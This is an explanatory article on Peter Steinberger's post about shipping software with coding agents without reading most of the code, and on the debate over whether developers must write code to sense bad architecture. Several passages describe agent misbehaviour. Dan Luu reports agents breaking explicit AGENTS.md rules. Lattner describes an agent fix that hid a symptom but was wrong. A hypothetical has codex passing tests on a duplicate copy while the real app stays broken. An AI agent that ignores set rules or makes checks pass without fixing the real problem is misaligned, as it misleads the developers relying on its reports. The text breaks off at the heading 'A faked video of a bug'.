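# Peter Steinberger's "Shipping at Inference-Speed" and the debate over coding agents and software architecture

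## Who Peter Steinberger is and what his post said

Peter Steinberger is an Austrian software developer known for PSPDFKit, a component that other companies build into their apps to display PDF files. In the second half of December 2025 he published a blog post, *Shipping at Inference-Speed*, about his work with coding agents, which are AI systems that write code and test it themselves. ("Inference" means running a trained model, and "shipping" software means releasing it.) Steinberger wrote that he could now make software about as fast as the model could generate it, and that he no longer read most of the code. He also rejected an argument then circulating among programmers, that a developer has to write code to notice when a program is badly structured.

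### Coding agents, architecture and technical debt

A coding agent is a language model combined with a program that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands, in a loop, until the task is done. A chatbot can also write code, but a person then has to copy the code into a project, run it and report any problems back. Two coding agents come up throughout the debate, Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic and codex from its rival OpenAI.

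Suppose the owner of a bakery that sells cakes online asks a coding agent to take 10 percent off orders above 50 euros. The model first outputs a command to search the website's code for the word "price". The surrounding program runs the search and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model picks a likely file from the result, opens it and outputs an edit that adds the discount. It then writes a test, a few lines of code that place a pretend order for 60 euros and check that the card charge and the receipt both come to 54. The test fails because the receipt still shows 60. The program adds the error message to the model's text, and a second search finds another copy of the price calculation in the code that prints receipts. The agent edits that copy too, runs the test again and, when it passes, reports that it has finished.

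In *The Factory Model*, Osmani compares this loop to the first days of a new engineer, who gets a specification, splits it into smaller tasks and explores unfamiliar code.

The price calculation has a second copy because a developer in a hurry once pasted it into the receipt code. Nothing broke at the time, but from then on anyone who changed the prices had to change them in both places, or customers would get receipts that didn't match what they had paid. This is a flaw in the program's architecture, which means how the program is split into parts, what each part is responsible for, and how data passes between them. In a sound version of the bakery's program, one part calculates the price and every other part gets the number from there.

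Programmers call this technical debt, where a shortcut saves time today but takes more time later. *Weeknote 2026 11* (2026) quotes a guide by Simon Willison, who co-created the web framework Django and writes a widely read blog on AI. He says teams take on this debt because the right way would take too long, and they hope the project lasts long enough for them to fix the code later. He thinks agents could eliminate the problem, since small clean-ups that were never anyone's priority now take little effort.

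Removing the debt in the bakery's code would have meant a refactor, which changes how code is organised without changing what it does. The agent would have deleted the second copy and made the receipt code fetch the total from the pricing code. Instead, it patched both copies, so the debt remains. The test passes either way, so an owner who checks only the discount and never opens the files cannot tell which happened. A developer who does not read the code is in much the same position, unless he finds out some other way.

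### From PSPDFKit to Claude Code

Steinberger grew up in rural Austria and started PSPDFKit in 2010. It began as a simple component for drawing PDF pages on a screen and grew into a company with Dropbox, Box and IBM among its customers, as Steinberger recounts in *A New Beginning*. The software ended up on more than a billion devices, according to Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer and recorded the interview *The creator of Clawd* with Steinberger in January 2026.

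Then he burned out. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying "I couldn't get code out anymore" and describing how he sat staring and felt empty. He sold his stake to the investment firm Insight Partners, booked a one-way ticket to Madrid and stayed away from the industry for about three years.

Accounts of his return differ somewhat. According to *Fortune*, he watched the AI boom start without him and came out of retirement because he wanted an autonomous assistant. The announcement on his own blog describes a move from Apple's platforms to web development and does not mention AI models. It does use the phrase "vibe coding", which usually means having a model write software without looking closely at the result, but he used it to describe following his curiosity without deadlines during his sabbatical. By the spring of 2025 he was working with Claude Code, which became the blog's main subject.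 His posts that year include "Commanding Your Claude Code Army" and "Slot Machines for Programmers", the second of which has Claude as its narrator. In another he introduced himself as a "Claudoholic" and wrote about where productivity becomes obsession. Lobsters, a link-sharing site for programmers, banned his blog as "startup slop" because he used agents to help write it, and he wrote a post about the dispute.

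During the autumn he moved most of his work from Claude Code to codex. In November he released the first version of the assistant that became OpenClaw, which made him famous outside programming circles within weeks of the post. Metacast's *The creator of Clawd* quotes him as saying that his record of code changes might seem to come from a company, but it was "one dude sitting at home having fun".

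Two facts about Steinberger affect how far to trust the post. He had spent more than a decade building a product that other developers depended on before he stopped reading code, so his experience is not evidence that a beginner could do the same. He also announced that he was joining OpenAI on 15 February 2026, seven or eight weeks after he wrote the post, as Willison noted that day. The post is full of praise for OpenAI's agent. Steinberger joked in it that he was "just writing a marketing-pitch for OpenAI", though he also said he preferred Anthropic's model Opus for general use and ran his own assistant on it.

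### The post and its date

Steinberger's central claim is that the amount of software he can make is now "mostly limited by inference time and hard thinking". He added that most software needs little hard thinking, because most apps take data in one form, perhaps store it, and show it to the user in another. He now expects code to work at the first attempt, which still amazed him in May 2025. "These days I don't read much code anymore," he wrote; he watches the agent's output scroll past and occasionally looks at an important part. He keeps the design in his head, including which components exist and how they fit together, and still spends real time choosing the outside software a project will rely on and deciding how data should flow through it. He dismisses the argument about architecture because he believes he can sense trouble from how an agent behaves, for instance when a job takes longer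 than it should. He cautioned, however, that he usually works alone and that his way of working would not suit a bigger team.

The subtitle on Steinberger's home page, "Why I stopped reading code and started watching it stream by", overstates the change described in the text under it. He had stopped reading code routinely, but he still looked at the important parts. A developer who works this way needs to be able to tell which parts are important.

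Steinberger published "Shipping at Inference-Speed" between about 18 and 31 December 2025. The web address includes the year 2025, and his everyday model in the post is gpt-5.2-codex, which OpenAI released around 18 December. By 2 January the post was at the top of his home page. People often date it to January 2026 because the discussion started around New Year and the trade press picked it up after the holidays.

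On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, the post drew a modest score and much suspicion. In the thread, reproduced on the mirror site frontpage, one commenter put Steinberger's spending on AI models at $51,000 in three months and asked what he had produced besides tools for spending more. Another had looked through his public projects and found mostly small demonstration apps, the sort of work language models do best. A third replied that his latest project, the assistant, reuses many of those small tools in something far larger. Somebody else doubted the speed-up itself, saying that people were gluing together impressive prototypes in a day 15 years ago and that polished apps still take years. Neither the commenters nor Steinberger had measurements, and his post is an experienced developer's report on his own habits.

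### The models of late 2025

Steinberger wrote the post at the end of two months of unusually frequent model releases. OpenAI announced GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, Google announced Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th, and a day later OpenAI announced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version for coding agents. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 within the week. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, according to Willison (2025), less than two weeks after OpenAI had reportedly declared a "code red" over its competitors.

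The competing models had similar scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test in which a model tries to fix real bugs from public software projects. The scores Willison collected that November were 76.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 77.2 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.9 for Codex-Max at its highest setting. Differences that small are little help in choosing an agent, and Steinberger told his readers to try the agents themselves because he found benchmarks harder and harder to trust.

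The models' ability to work for long periods changed more visibly. A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job fills that window with files, commands and error messages. OpenAI trained Codex-Max to summarise its own session when the window was nearly full and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. This made jobs of several hours practical. Willison was also most impressed by this endurance, more than by a correct result from a single prompt. He told LeadDev, in *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026), that the new models could keep calling tools for hours without getting worse.

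Many programmers describe those weeks as a break with what came before. Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who coined "vibe coding", wrote in February 2026 that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a passage that Willison reposted. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, gives part of the credit to the calendar, because the Christmas break gave people with busy jobs a couple of weeks to try the new models. (Martin Fowler, a veteran writer on software design, puts GPT-5.2 in November, as others have done. It came out in December.)

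Orosz was one of those people. Over the break he had agents build features he had been putting off for months, and released a few hundred lines of code, some of it from his phone while travelling. *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?* (2026), his article for The Pragmatic Engineer, is often cited as a sign of the turn. But Orosz reviewed what the agent produced, the work was low-risk, and automated tests covered all the business logic. His experience is good evidence that the models had improved, but it doesn't support leaving code unread.

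The reason they improved so suddenly is less clear. Willison told LeadDev that it was reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model makes many attempts and a score on each one steers it towards what works. This suits code well because a computer can check the result. "It either compiles or it doesn't," he said. In the same article, Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb attributed the improvement to users, who had learned to handle the models better and had better tools and guardrails around them. Both changes happened in the same months, as did the holidays, so personal accounts cannot separate their effects.

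Thorsten Ball, who works on Amp, another coding agent, had come to find typing code by hand as tiresome as filling in a paper form. In *Joy and Curiosity 68*, a newsletter from around New Year, he recommended Steinberger's post as a "great snapshot" of how far coding agents had come by the end of the year. But in the same issue he linked to the year-end notes of Fogus, a maintainer of the programming language Clojure, who reported "zero success" with language models in that work and said that code was not his bottleneck. Fogus's experience is compatible with Steinberger's post, because Steinberger had claimed only that *most* software is easy, and designing a programming language is close to the opposite of moving data from one form to another.

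The post's comparison of models is now out of date. Steinberger preferred codex because it would silently read files for 10 or 15 minutes before writing anything, while Opus started sooner and missed things. He found that codex could take four times as long on a job and still save him time, because he didn't have to go back and fix its fixes. He also liked that GPT-5.2's training data ran to the end of August 2025, about five months later than Opus's, and so covered more of the latest tools. He doesn't make clear which Opus he meant. The only version he names is 4.0, from May 2025, and he was already doing most of his coding in codex when Opus 4.5 arrived, so the comparison may not be a fair test of 4.5, the model others were excited about that winter. Before the end of February 2026, the programmer Max Woolf, whom Willison quotes, was writing about Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3, and both companies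 have since replaced those too. Steinberger himself hoped that Anthropic was already working on an Opus 5 and would regain the lead.

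## Does a developer have to write code to notice bad architecture?

Steinberger put the argument he was rejecting into half a sentence: "one needs to write code in order to feel bad architecture", and working through agents breaks that connection. He gave no name or link, and said only that it had come up a few weeks earlier. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. When a program has a bad structure, changes to it are awkward to make.
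2. A developer who types the change feels the awkwardness and starts to rethink the structure.
3. An agent makes the awkward change without complaint.
4. So a developer who hands the change to an agent gets no warning, and the structure gets worse.

Suppose the owner of the bakery website wants the label on each cake box to list allergens. Only the code that draws the product page has the allergen list, and the label printer comes after the basket, the payment and the order. A developer working by hand has to pass the list through all three, though none of them uses it. In the second file, she will probably ask why the allergens are part of a web page. She can then move them to the code that describes the cakes, where the page and the printer can both get them. The resistance she met is friction. An agent can pass the list through every file in a couple of minutes, so the developer who asked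 for the change gets the new label without meeting that friction.

The conclusion also assumes that nothing else would have warned her. She might have noticed the problem while reading the change, heard about it from a colleague, or inferred it from the agent's behavior. Steinberger's reply disputes this assumption. Working by hand also doesn't guarantee enough friction to warn a developer. The developer who once pasted the price calculation into the receipt code was working by hand, and pasting it was easy.

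### Who was making the argument

Several people published something close to it in the last months of 2025. On October 30, seven to nine weeks before Steinberger's post, Jeremy Howard, who teaches programming and AI through fast.ai, published *Build to Last* (Howard, 2025). It is his account of a conversation that month with Chris Lattner, who created Apple's programming language Swift and LLVM, the compiler software that Swift and many other languages use. Lattner described a senior engineer who had given an agent a bug report. The agent's fix made the symptom disappear but was completely wrong, and merging it would have added "a ton of code that's just in the wrong place". The engineer recognized this and didn't merge it. Lattner worries that people will get used to not even trying to understand the code, because he thinks a product can only develop if the team understands its architecture.

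He did not say that this understanding has to come from typing. He uses AI himself and puts the gain at 10 to 20 percent. Howard had an interest in the answer, since he opened the article with an advertisement for his course on craftsmanship with AI and later recommended his own tool, Solveit.

Unmesh Joshi's *The Learning Loop and LLMs* (2025), published five days later, is closer to the argument because Joshi treats building as the way developers find out what the design should be. He argues that software development doesn't work like an assembly line, since nobody can complete the design before the implementation. An AI can produce a solution in seconds, he wrote, but the developer then misses what they would have learned by struggling to build it. Fowler (2025), whose site carried the article, wrote in summary that the models are useful, but that their help is illusory if it cuts short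 the learning the profession depends on.

Like Joshi, Steinberger thinks that design comes out of building. In his interview with Orosz, he made fun of people who write a specification for hours and then let the machines build all day, and he asked how anyone can know what they want to build before they have built it. But he and Joshi disagree about whether the developer has to write the code by hand.

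Sean Goedecke, a software engineer and blogger, made a related argument about people in *You can't design software you don't work on*. He argued that only the engineers who work on a large system can usefully take part in designing it, because the decisions depend on details such as whether one part of the program can access information held by another. He was criticising architects who draw up plans for other teams to carry out. A forum user called codeinabox shared the post on 27 December, so it probably appeared too late to be what Steinberger had in mind.

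Goedecke's argument also fits Steinberger less well than it seems to. Goedecke makes an exception for brand-new projects and the few that can be rewritten at will, and much of Steinberger's work that year was new. Goedecke also complains that architects take credit for a design and escape the blame when it fails. Orosz likewise brought up the architect who is never on call, and noted that Steinberger answers for whatever he ships. Goedecke's argument is stronger against someone who directs agents in an old system that has paying customers and can't be rewritten.

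Thorsten Ball, the Amp developer, gives the clearest description of how typing code helps a developer notice design questions. In *Joy and Curiosity 76*, about two months after he had recommended Steinberger's post, Ball reported that he had written ten or twenty lines by hand that week. While typing the code for a list of connected clients, he stopped to wonder whether more than one client would ever need to connect. Only one would, so the program didn't need a list. An agent, he wrote, "is happy to pick an answer for you" without mentioning the question.

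Ball's list wasn't awkward and would have worked, but other parts of the program would later have had to handle many clients that never appeared. So besides producing friction, typing code can make a developer put into words a decision he didn't know was open. Ball thinks this matters when someone is building something new and has to learn how it should behave. He would let the agent write most other software, and he wasn't sure how long new projects would remain an exception.

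None of these writers claimed that a developer must write code to notice bad architecture. Steinberger may have been responding to a tweet or summarizing a general sentiment.

### Steinberger's reply

Steinberger "couldn't disagree more" with the idea that a developer has to write code to notice bad architecture. He wrote that someone who has spent enough time with agents knows how long a task should take, and that he himself gets suspicious when codex fails to solve one from a single prompt. When prompts start taking too long, or he sees something ugly go past on the screen, he deals with it right away instead of setting aside whole days for cleanup, as he used to.

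He gave a fuller version in the interview, which Orosz released on 28 January 2026. "I feel the friction when I prompt," he says in the transcript by Versolexis. He sees the code flying by and notices how long the agent takes, whether it pushes back on his request, and whether the result looks messy or makes sense. If a job takes much longer than he guessed, he concludes that he "messed up somewhere".

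Watching the code fly by and judging whether the result is messy both involve looking at code. In a later interview on Lex Fridman's podcast (*#491*), Steinberger said he doesn't read "the boring parts of code". His reply therefore makes a fair case that a developer can notice bad architecture without writing code, but a much weaker case that a developer can notice it without looking at any. Pushback from the model helps only if it comes at the right moment, and in Ball's example there would have been none. For the code he doesn't read, Steinberger has to rely mostly on the delay and the failed first attempt.

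### When a slow agent is a warning

Bad structure should slow an agent down, because if the logic for one thing is scattered over the program, the agent has more places to find, edit and test, and more can break.

Suppose the bakery starts to sell gift vouchers, and its developer, who has worked with codex for a year, expects the job to take 30 minutes. It takes 90. The agent changed the pricing code, ran the tests and found that the receipts were now wrong. It corrected those, then found the same problem in the refunds and then in the monthly sales report, because each part had its own copy of the price calculation. The developer has read none of this code and knows only that the job took too long, so he asks the agent which files it had to change and why. He learns about the four copies and has the agent move the calculation into one place. The next price change takes 15 minutes. In this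 case Steinberger is right, because the developer found the flaw without writing any code, and a colleague working by hand would have found nothing more.

The task could also have taken 90 minutes for other reasons. The prompt may have been vague, the payment company's documentation out of date, or OpenAI's servers busy. The tests may also have been slow. Lattner warned in his talk with Howard that AI makes it tempting to produce too many tests, which take a long time to run and often depend on small details of the code, so they break when the architecture changes. When Steinberger says that he messed up somewhere, he leaves open whether the problem was in the program or in his instructions. The delay gives him a reason to ask whether something is wrong, and a false alarm takes only a few minutes of his time.

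A missed problem can do far more damage. Suppose the bakery next wants a page where cafés can order in bulk. The developer again expects the work to take 30 minutes. The agent copies the existing price calculation into the new page, adds a minimum order and finishes in 12 minutes. It succeeds on the first try and raises no objection, and the tests pass. The code looks fine as it scrolls past because it is a copy of good code. Six months later, the tax rate on cakes changes. The developer has the agent update the pricing code, but the copy on the bulk-order page keeps the old rate, so every café gets a wrong invoice.

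The agent was quick because it copied the calculation. Taking on technical debt speeds up the current task and delays only later ones. A developer who judges by how long the agent takes will notice old debt when it slows a new change, but will tend to be pleased with the agent when it adds more. Writing the code by hand would hardly have helped, since a person can paste a calculation in seconds too, but that person at least knows there are now two copies. An automatic check for duplicated code could also have caught the duplicate, whoever wrote the page.

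Something very similar happened to Alberto Fortin, an experienced developer whom Willison quotes in *After months of coding with LLMs*, from May 2025. Fortin was rebuilding an existing system with Claude and the AI code editor Cursor, and prioritizing speed. When he reviewed the code properly, he found two similarly named files in the same folder that did much the same job in different ways. He was using older models than the ones Steinberger was praising by December. He was also new to the programming language and the database, so he had little basis for judging how long anything should take.

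Success at the first attempt can also mislead. Random Chaos' *After 7 Months of Vibe-Coding, a Dev Rewrites His Kubernetes TUI* summarises the story of k10s, a dashboard for people who run software on large groups of computers. Its developer built it almost entirely through Claude, over about 30 weekends and 234 saved changes. Early on, one feature after another worked on the first try, including a polished view of all the graphics processors, so anyone applying Steinberger's one-shot test would have thought the project healthy. Then he switched back to some older screens and found empty tables and out-of-date figures. When he read the code for the first time, he found a single 1,690-line file in which one object held everything from the parts of the screen to the connection with the computers.

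A third developer reached the same point faster and then changed how he worked. Lalit Maganti's *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI* (2026) describes about 250 hours of work with coding agents on syntaqlite, a set of tools for the database SQLite. Through most of January he left almost all the design and all the coding to Claude, and the result worked reasonably well. Late that month he reviewed the code in detail and found "complete spaghetti", large parts of which he didn't understand. He threw it away and started again, still with AI. In a passage that the blog Please Engage (2026) quotes, he says that he now stepped back after every large batch of generated code and asked, "is this ugly?" Sometimes the AI could clean it up. At other times he could see a larger reorganisation that the AI could not, and he told it what to do.

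Maganti's experience complicates both sides' arguments. He missed the bad structure for weeks because the features worked, but he found it by reading the code. He kept the second version in order by looking at it often and refactoring, without having to go back to typing everything himself.

It isn't clear that any of the three watched for delays the way Steinberger does, so he might have caught some of these problems sooner. Neither his post nor the interview gives a count of how often his suspicions were right, and he can't know how much he has missed in code he has never read. A simple, fair test would have him write down his time estimate before each prompt and have someone else read the resulting code, whether or not the agent overran.

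### Where the feeling comes from

In two of the stories Steinberger told Orosz, he learned of a design problem without writing code. The first is about a Twitter analysis tool, an old side project he resumed in spring 2025. The tool worked at first, then became sluggish because database triggers, which are rules that run automatically when certain data comes in, were keeping the database busy. The model couldn't find the cause because the triggers were in a single file with a name that was hard to search for. Steinberger eventually asked whether the operation had any side effects, and then he could fix the problem. "Everything is just the right question away," he said in the Versolexis transcript. Orosz objected that asking the right question takes knowledge and expertise, and Steinberger agreed: "Experience helps me."

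The other story comes from PSPDFKit, long before coding agents existed. Steinberger had designed its link handling on the assumption that a document might contain a few hundred links. Then a customer complained that a PDF took four minutes to load. It was a 50,000-page Bible with more than 100 links on each page. Steinberger spent about two months redesigning the internals without breaking the product for everybody else. He had written this software by hand, and he still learned from a customer that the design was wrong. Some flaws appear only in use, so a developer won't find them beforehand by writing the code or by watching an agent write it.

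Still, much of his feeling for structure seems to come from working on code directly. One of his early jobs was to repair a magazine app that consisted of one file with thousands of lines, where fixing anything broke something else. He said it felt like a house of cards, and he told the client he would rewrite it in a month. This fits the argument that developers notice bad architecture through the difficulty of changing code. The rewrite took two months, twice his estimate. Guessing how long an agent will need is probably easier to learn, because the jobs are short and he finds out many times a day whether he was right. But he has to relearn it with every new agent. Codex could be so much slower than Opus that many ordinary jobs would have seemed suspiciously long on his first day with it.

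He also spent years in charge of other people's code. PSPDFKit had 70 employees when he sold his shares, and he had learned to accept code that wasn't exactly what he would have written. The founder of the database company RavenDB draws the same parallel in *15+ years of working with coding agents*. He could no longer keep track of every line once he had somewhere between five and ten full-time developers. The best evidence on Steinberger's side is that lead developers have always had to judge the structure of programs they mostly didn't write.

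But the people working under the two founders did write the code, and people who keep running into a bad design complain about it. When agents write all the code, nobody is left to complain, and Zechner (2026) argues that developers then feel the pain only when it is too late. Both founders had also programmed for years before they handed the work to others.

The skill seems to carry over to languages in which the developer has written little code. Steinberger called himself "so bad at Go", a programming language he now uses for command-line tools, and said he gets by on his understanding of how systems fit together. He also said he had learned more about software architecture that year than in the previous five. If that's true, a developer can keep learning about design without writing code. But Steinberger already had about 15 years of experience, and someone without it might learn much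 less in the same year.

When Orosz asked what he would tell new graduates, Steinberger said they should be "infinitely curious" and admitted that the market would be harder to enter. He said they need to build things to gain experience, but he doubted that they need to write a lot of code. He advised them to study complicated open-source projects and ask an AI, which never loses patience, why the developers built them that way. He said people usually learn this sort of thing through pain, and he thought it an advantage that beginners are not "tainted by experience".

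That is a guess about other people, and it fits badly with his own stories. He found the database triggers because he suspected a side effect, and a graduate who has never been surprised by one may not think to ask. When Orosz asked how he would rebuild PSPDFKit today, Steinberger said he could run the company with 30 percent of the staff but would want "really senior engineers" who know which parts are important. Experiments on how people learn with AI are better evidence than his opinion.

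### Steering without typing

Edward Yang's March 2026 blog post *Read Less, Steer More* takes a position between the two. Junior programmers he was coaching found that agents made them read far more than they were used to, and they asked him how to get better at it. Yang replied that anyone who treats the agent's output as a pile of code to read has already lost. He says a programmer who wants to understand every line should treat the agent as "a really fast typist", tell it exactly where things should go, and make it justify anything that makes no sense. He compares this to having someone repaint the walls and move the couch to your specifications. He points out that nobody complains about reading code they have just written, and says closely directed code is almost as familiar.

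Despite the title, Yang wants beginners to read a lot of code. He says they should spend some time with automatic approval off, so that they have to read each edit before accepting it, because this trains their intuition for what the models do. He also says anyone who needs to type code to work out where it belongs should do so, at least at first. He thus thinks only some people need to write code, and only at some stages of learning, whereas the argument is that everybody does.

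His method would probably have prevented the bakery's last mistake. A developer who steers this closely would have had to decide where the cafés' prices come from before the agent wrote anything, and would have told it to use the existing calculation. Similarly, a developer who has to name each file the allergen list should pass through will be tired of it by the third. But steering like this takes nearly constant attention. Steinberger told Orosz that he runs five to ten agents at once on his assistant, and he could not direct that many line by line.

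## How Steinberger worked with agents at the end of 2025

Steinberger ran several agents at once, so he couldn't check everything they did and needed them to catch most of their own mistakes. Much of the method in his December post is meant to help them do that, starting with the kind of program he asks them to write.

### Starting with a command-line program

Whatever he wants to build, Steinberger starts with a CLI, a program that takes typed commands and prints text. An agent can run such a program and read the output to check its own work, which Steinberger calls "closing the loop." To test a button, the agent has to open the app, click and interpret a picture of the screen. The bakery's developer might begin with a command that takes the contents of a basket and prints the price, so that the agent can check a discount without anyone's help.

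He had long wanted a browser extension that summarises YouTube videos. He first made a command-line version, which turns a video or a web page into plain text and passes it to a model. Once that worked well, he built the whole extension in a day.

He also prefers CLIs as tools for the agents themselves. The main alternative is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside services, which usually puts a description of every available function into the model's context window in advance. In a passage that Willison quoted in October 2025, Steinberger said the MCP connection to GitHub, the site where most programmers share code, used 23,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). GitHub's own CLI does nearly the same things and takes up no space in the context window until the agent calls it. If the agent gets a command wrong, the CLI prints help text that the agent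 can use to try again. According to Versolexis's transcript, Steinberger also told Orosz that a model requesting a list of 500 cities from an MCP service gets all 500, but it can filter a CLI's output and read only the ones it needs.

He takes more care in choosing the programming language and the dependencies, the outside software a project relies on. He uses TypeScript for websites, Swift for Mac apps and Go for command-line tools. He hadn't considered Go until a few months earlier, and adopted it because agents write it well and its simple type system makes automatic checks fast. Before he accepts a dependency, he looks at how well its developers maintain it, what other packages it requires and how popular it is, since a popular one will appear more often in a model's training data. This favours established software, even over a better library that is too new to be in that data.

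### Discussing a change, then writing "build"

Claude Code has a "plan mode", in which the model can read the code but can't edit it until the user approves a plan. Steinberger regards this as a workaround for older models, which were so bad at following instructions that their editing tools had to be taken away. With codex, he instead asks a question, lets the model search the web and explore the code, and works out a plan with it. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for OpenClaw*), he says phrases like "discuss" and "give me options" keep the model from starting too early. When he is happy with the plan, he writes "build", and codex may then work for 20 minutes or more. If it asks questions first, he often skims them, decides the code contains the answers, and tells it to read more code.

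Steinberger used to dictate long prompts, so many that he once lost his voice. By December he often typed a few words and added a screenshot, such as a picture of a badly spaced button with "fix padding". When he has already solved a problem in another project, he points codex to that project and tells it to do the same in the new one. He says this works almost every time. Copying a solution can also copy its flaws, but when he finds a better pattern, he has one agent apply it to all his recent Go projects.

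Steinberger added new ideas to Codex's queue as they occurred to him while it worked. He saw little need for the systems other developers were building, in which agents assign tasks and message each other, because "usually I'm the bottleneck". A system that takes a complete plan and returns a finished program wouldn't have suited him either, since he got many of his ideas by playing with what he had just built.

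The programmer Dan Luu, who does write scripts that keep groups of agents working without him, gives some support to this in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. In 2026 he found that after a few days or a week alone, the agents were usually still producing something useful, but far less than when he checked on them daily.

### Several projects and one main branch

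Steinberger usually works on three to eight projects at a time, depending on how complex they are. One big project gets most of his attention, and the smaller ones need a few minutes now and then. He finds the switching tiring and can manage it only at home, in silence. It also leads to mistakes. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he sometimes typed a prompt into the wrong window, and the agent then spent 20 minutes trying to interpret a request that made no sense in that project.

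Programmers in a team normally make each change on a branch, a separate line of development, and merge it into the main branch when it is ready. Steinberger commits straight to main, saving each change directly into the current version of the program. He doesn't want to remember several states of the same project, and he expects parallel copies to conflict when he merges them. He almost never goes back to an earlier version. If he dislikes a result, he asks the model to change it.

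Agents that share one copy of the code can interfere with each other. Codex, unlike Claude Code, was not notified when another session had changed a file. Steinberger therefore runs related tasks one after another, or keeps simultaneous ones far apart in the code. He saves the biggest refactors for when he is busy with something else. While he wrote the post, agents were refactoring four projects, and he expected each refactor to take one or two hours.

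Before a change goes into main, the agent runs what codex calls the "gate", which checks the code for common errors, builds the program and runs all the tests. It does this on Steinberger's own computer because he doesn't want to wait ten minutes for a server. He admitted to Orosz, in Versolexis, that main "slips a little bit" sometimes. That is a small interruption for someone working alone, but in a team everybody who fetched the latest version would get the fault, and two people's agents could be rewriting the same files. Steinberger makes his caveat about bigger teams at this point in the post.

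### Notes for the agent and the compaction setting

An agent starts each session without any information about the project, so Steinberger keeps notes on the project's parts and features in a docs folder. A script and instructions in a file called AGENTS.md make the model read the relevant notes before it works on certain topics. The agents write most of the notes, and he often lets them choose the filename. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the model will probably search for the same name next time. The notes are most useful in large projects, and he doesn't keep them for every project.

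Steinberger refactors when prompts start to take too long, but in the Fridman interview he said that he also asks the agent what it could refactor after almost every feature. At that point the session still contains a record of what failed and had to be retried. The question might have exposed the copied price calculation on the bakery's bulk-order page, which hadn't slowed anything down. Steinberger says that developers who skip this step eventually get stuck. He suspects that some of the people who complain about a model getting worse have let their own code get worse.

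He used to start a fresh session for each task, but with GPT-5.2 he stopped, partly because codex works faster when it has already loaded the files. Long sessions need compaction, so he changed the point at which it starts. The context window holds about 273,000 tokens. He lets codex take in up to 25,000 tokens from a single command, because the default was small enough to cut off material without any warning. He keeps another 15,000 in reserve and calculates the limit like this:

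273,000 − (25,000 + 15,000) = 233,000 tokens

Suppose a session has reached 232,000 tokens when the agent opens a huge log file. Codex adds at most 25,000 tokens of it, which brings the total to 257,000. That exceeds the limit, so compaction starts, with 16,000 tokens still free for the summary. If the limit had been 260,000, the same file could have taken the session past the end of the window. If Steinberger allowed bigger reads of 50,000 tokens per command, the formula would lower the limit to 208,000, and compaction would start earlier.

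Steinberger tells readers not to be scared of compaction. It slows the work down, but he finds it often acts like a review, because the model looks at the code again and finds bugs. One job, converting part of his program VibeTunnel, ran for more than five hours and through several compactions.

Luu had more trouble. When he ran a handful of agents, they broke explicit rules in AGENTS.md a few times a day. On a friend's suggestion, he added a line telling them to reread the instructions after each compaction, and the violations fell to one every week or two. Luu says this may have been a placebo, and by 2026 he no longer seemed to need the line. Models usually follow rules in a text file, but not always, so an automatic test is safer for anything that must never happen.

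### Oracle, and why he needed it less

When codex got stuck, Steinberger used to have it write everything relevant into a file. He then put the question to GPT-5 Pro, a slower and more powerful OpenAI model. In late November he built a CLI called oracle so that the agent could do this without him. Oracle sends GPT-5 Pro a question and the necessary files, and keeps track of the session so that the agent can collect the answer later. An answer could take from ten minutes to more than an hour, during which the model might go through some 50 websites. Steinberger says the answers were almost always right. He mentioned oracle in codex's instructions, and codex sometimes called it without being asked.

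He used oracle several times a day until GPT-5.2 came out, and then only a few times a week. He takes the drop as a sign of how much better the new model was at real programming. That change is more informative to a developer than a point or two on a benchmark, because it comes from Steinberger's daily work. But he was comparing only two or three weeks with about as many before the release, and he doesn't say whether the problems were equally hard. The Lex Fridman Podcast dates the post to 28 December, 17 days after the release of GPT-5.2, and oracle was only about a month old at the time.

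### What he still decides and reads

Steinberger designs the system himself, including how data flows, how the parts communicate, and what runs on the server or on the user's device. He finds these questions harder to explain to a model.

He also decides what to leave out. Any feature is only a prompt away, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, but "oftentimes you pay a price that you don't even realize". An agent could probably add birthday reminders to the bakery's website in ten minutes, but every later change to the customer accounts would have to keep the reminders working. Steinberger asks whether a new feature for his own assistant belongs in the core or in an optional plugin.

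In the same interview, he said that he skips the boring parts of code, such as the alignment of a button. He has to "read and review" code that touches the database, and he also looks over code that strangers send him. This is a firmer rule than the one in the post.

Steinberger also leaves code unread for reasons other than boredom. In the Orosz interview, he described a fix for a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Such bugs are hard to find and easy to fix incorrectly. He didn't read the code for this fix because he trusted the way the agent had tested it.

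### Closing the loop

The bug was in a Mac app that couldn't find a remote gateway, a program on another machine that it needed to connect to. Steinberger's TypeScript code could find the same gateway. He told Orosz that Mac apps are annoying to debug because somebody has to build the app, start it, look at the screen and report that it still doesn't work. So he told codex to write a CLI just for debugging that called the same code as the app, and to keep running it and changing the code until the connection worked. An hour later codex reported a race condition and a wrong setting. Steinberger thought this sounded sensible and saw no need to look at the code.

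He took the same approach when his assistant, which can run on models from several companies, kept breaking because of small differences in how the models call tools. He had codex design tests that install the whole assistant in a Docker container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a fresh computer. The tests then connect to the real models and have each one create an image and describe what is in it. Codex ran the tests and fixed the differences it found without his help, though this "took forever".

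Steinberger argues that working this way improves the architecture, because he has to design each program so that an agent can check it. The Mac example supports this, since the debugging CLI can call the app's connection code only if that code is separate from the windows and buttons. Programmers advised each other to make code easy to test long before coding agents, but many ignored the advice because they found tests tedious to write. Steinberger says he never liked writing them either.

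The important condition in his prompt was that the CLI had to use the same code as the app. If codex had written a second version of the connection code for the CLI, it could have fixed that version and passed the tests while leaving the app broken. A race condition adds another risk, because the bug may not appear during a test. Starting the Mac app a few times afterwards would have been a quick check for both problems, but Steinberger doesn't mention doing it.

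### A faked video of a bug

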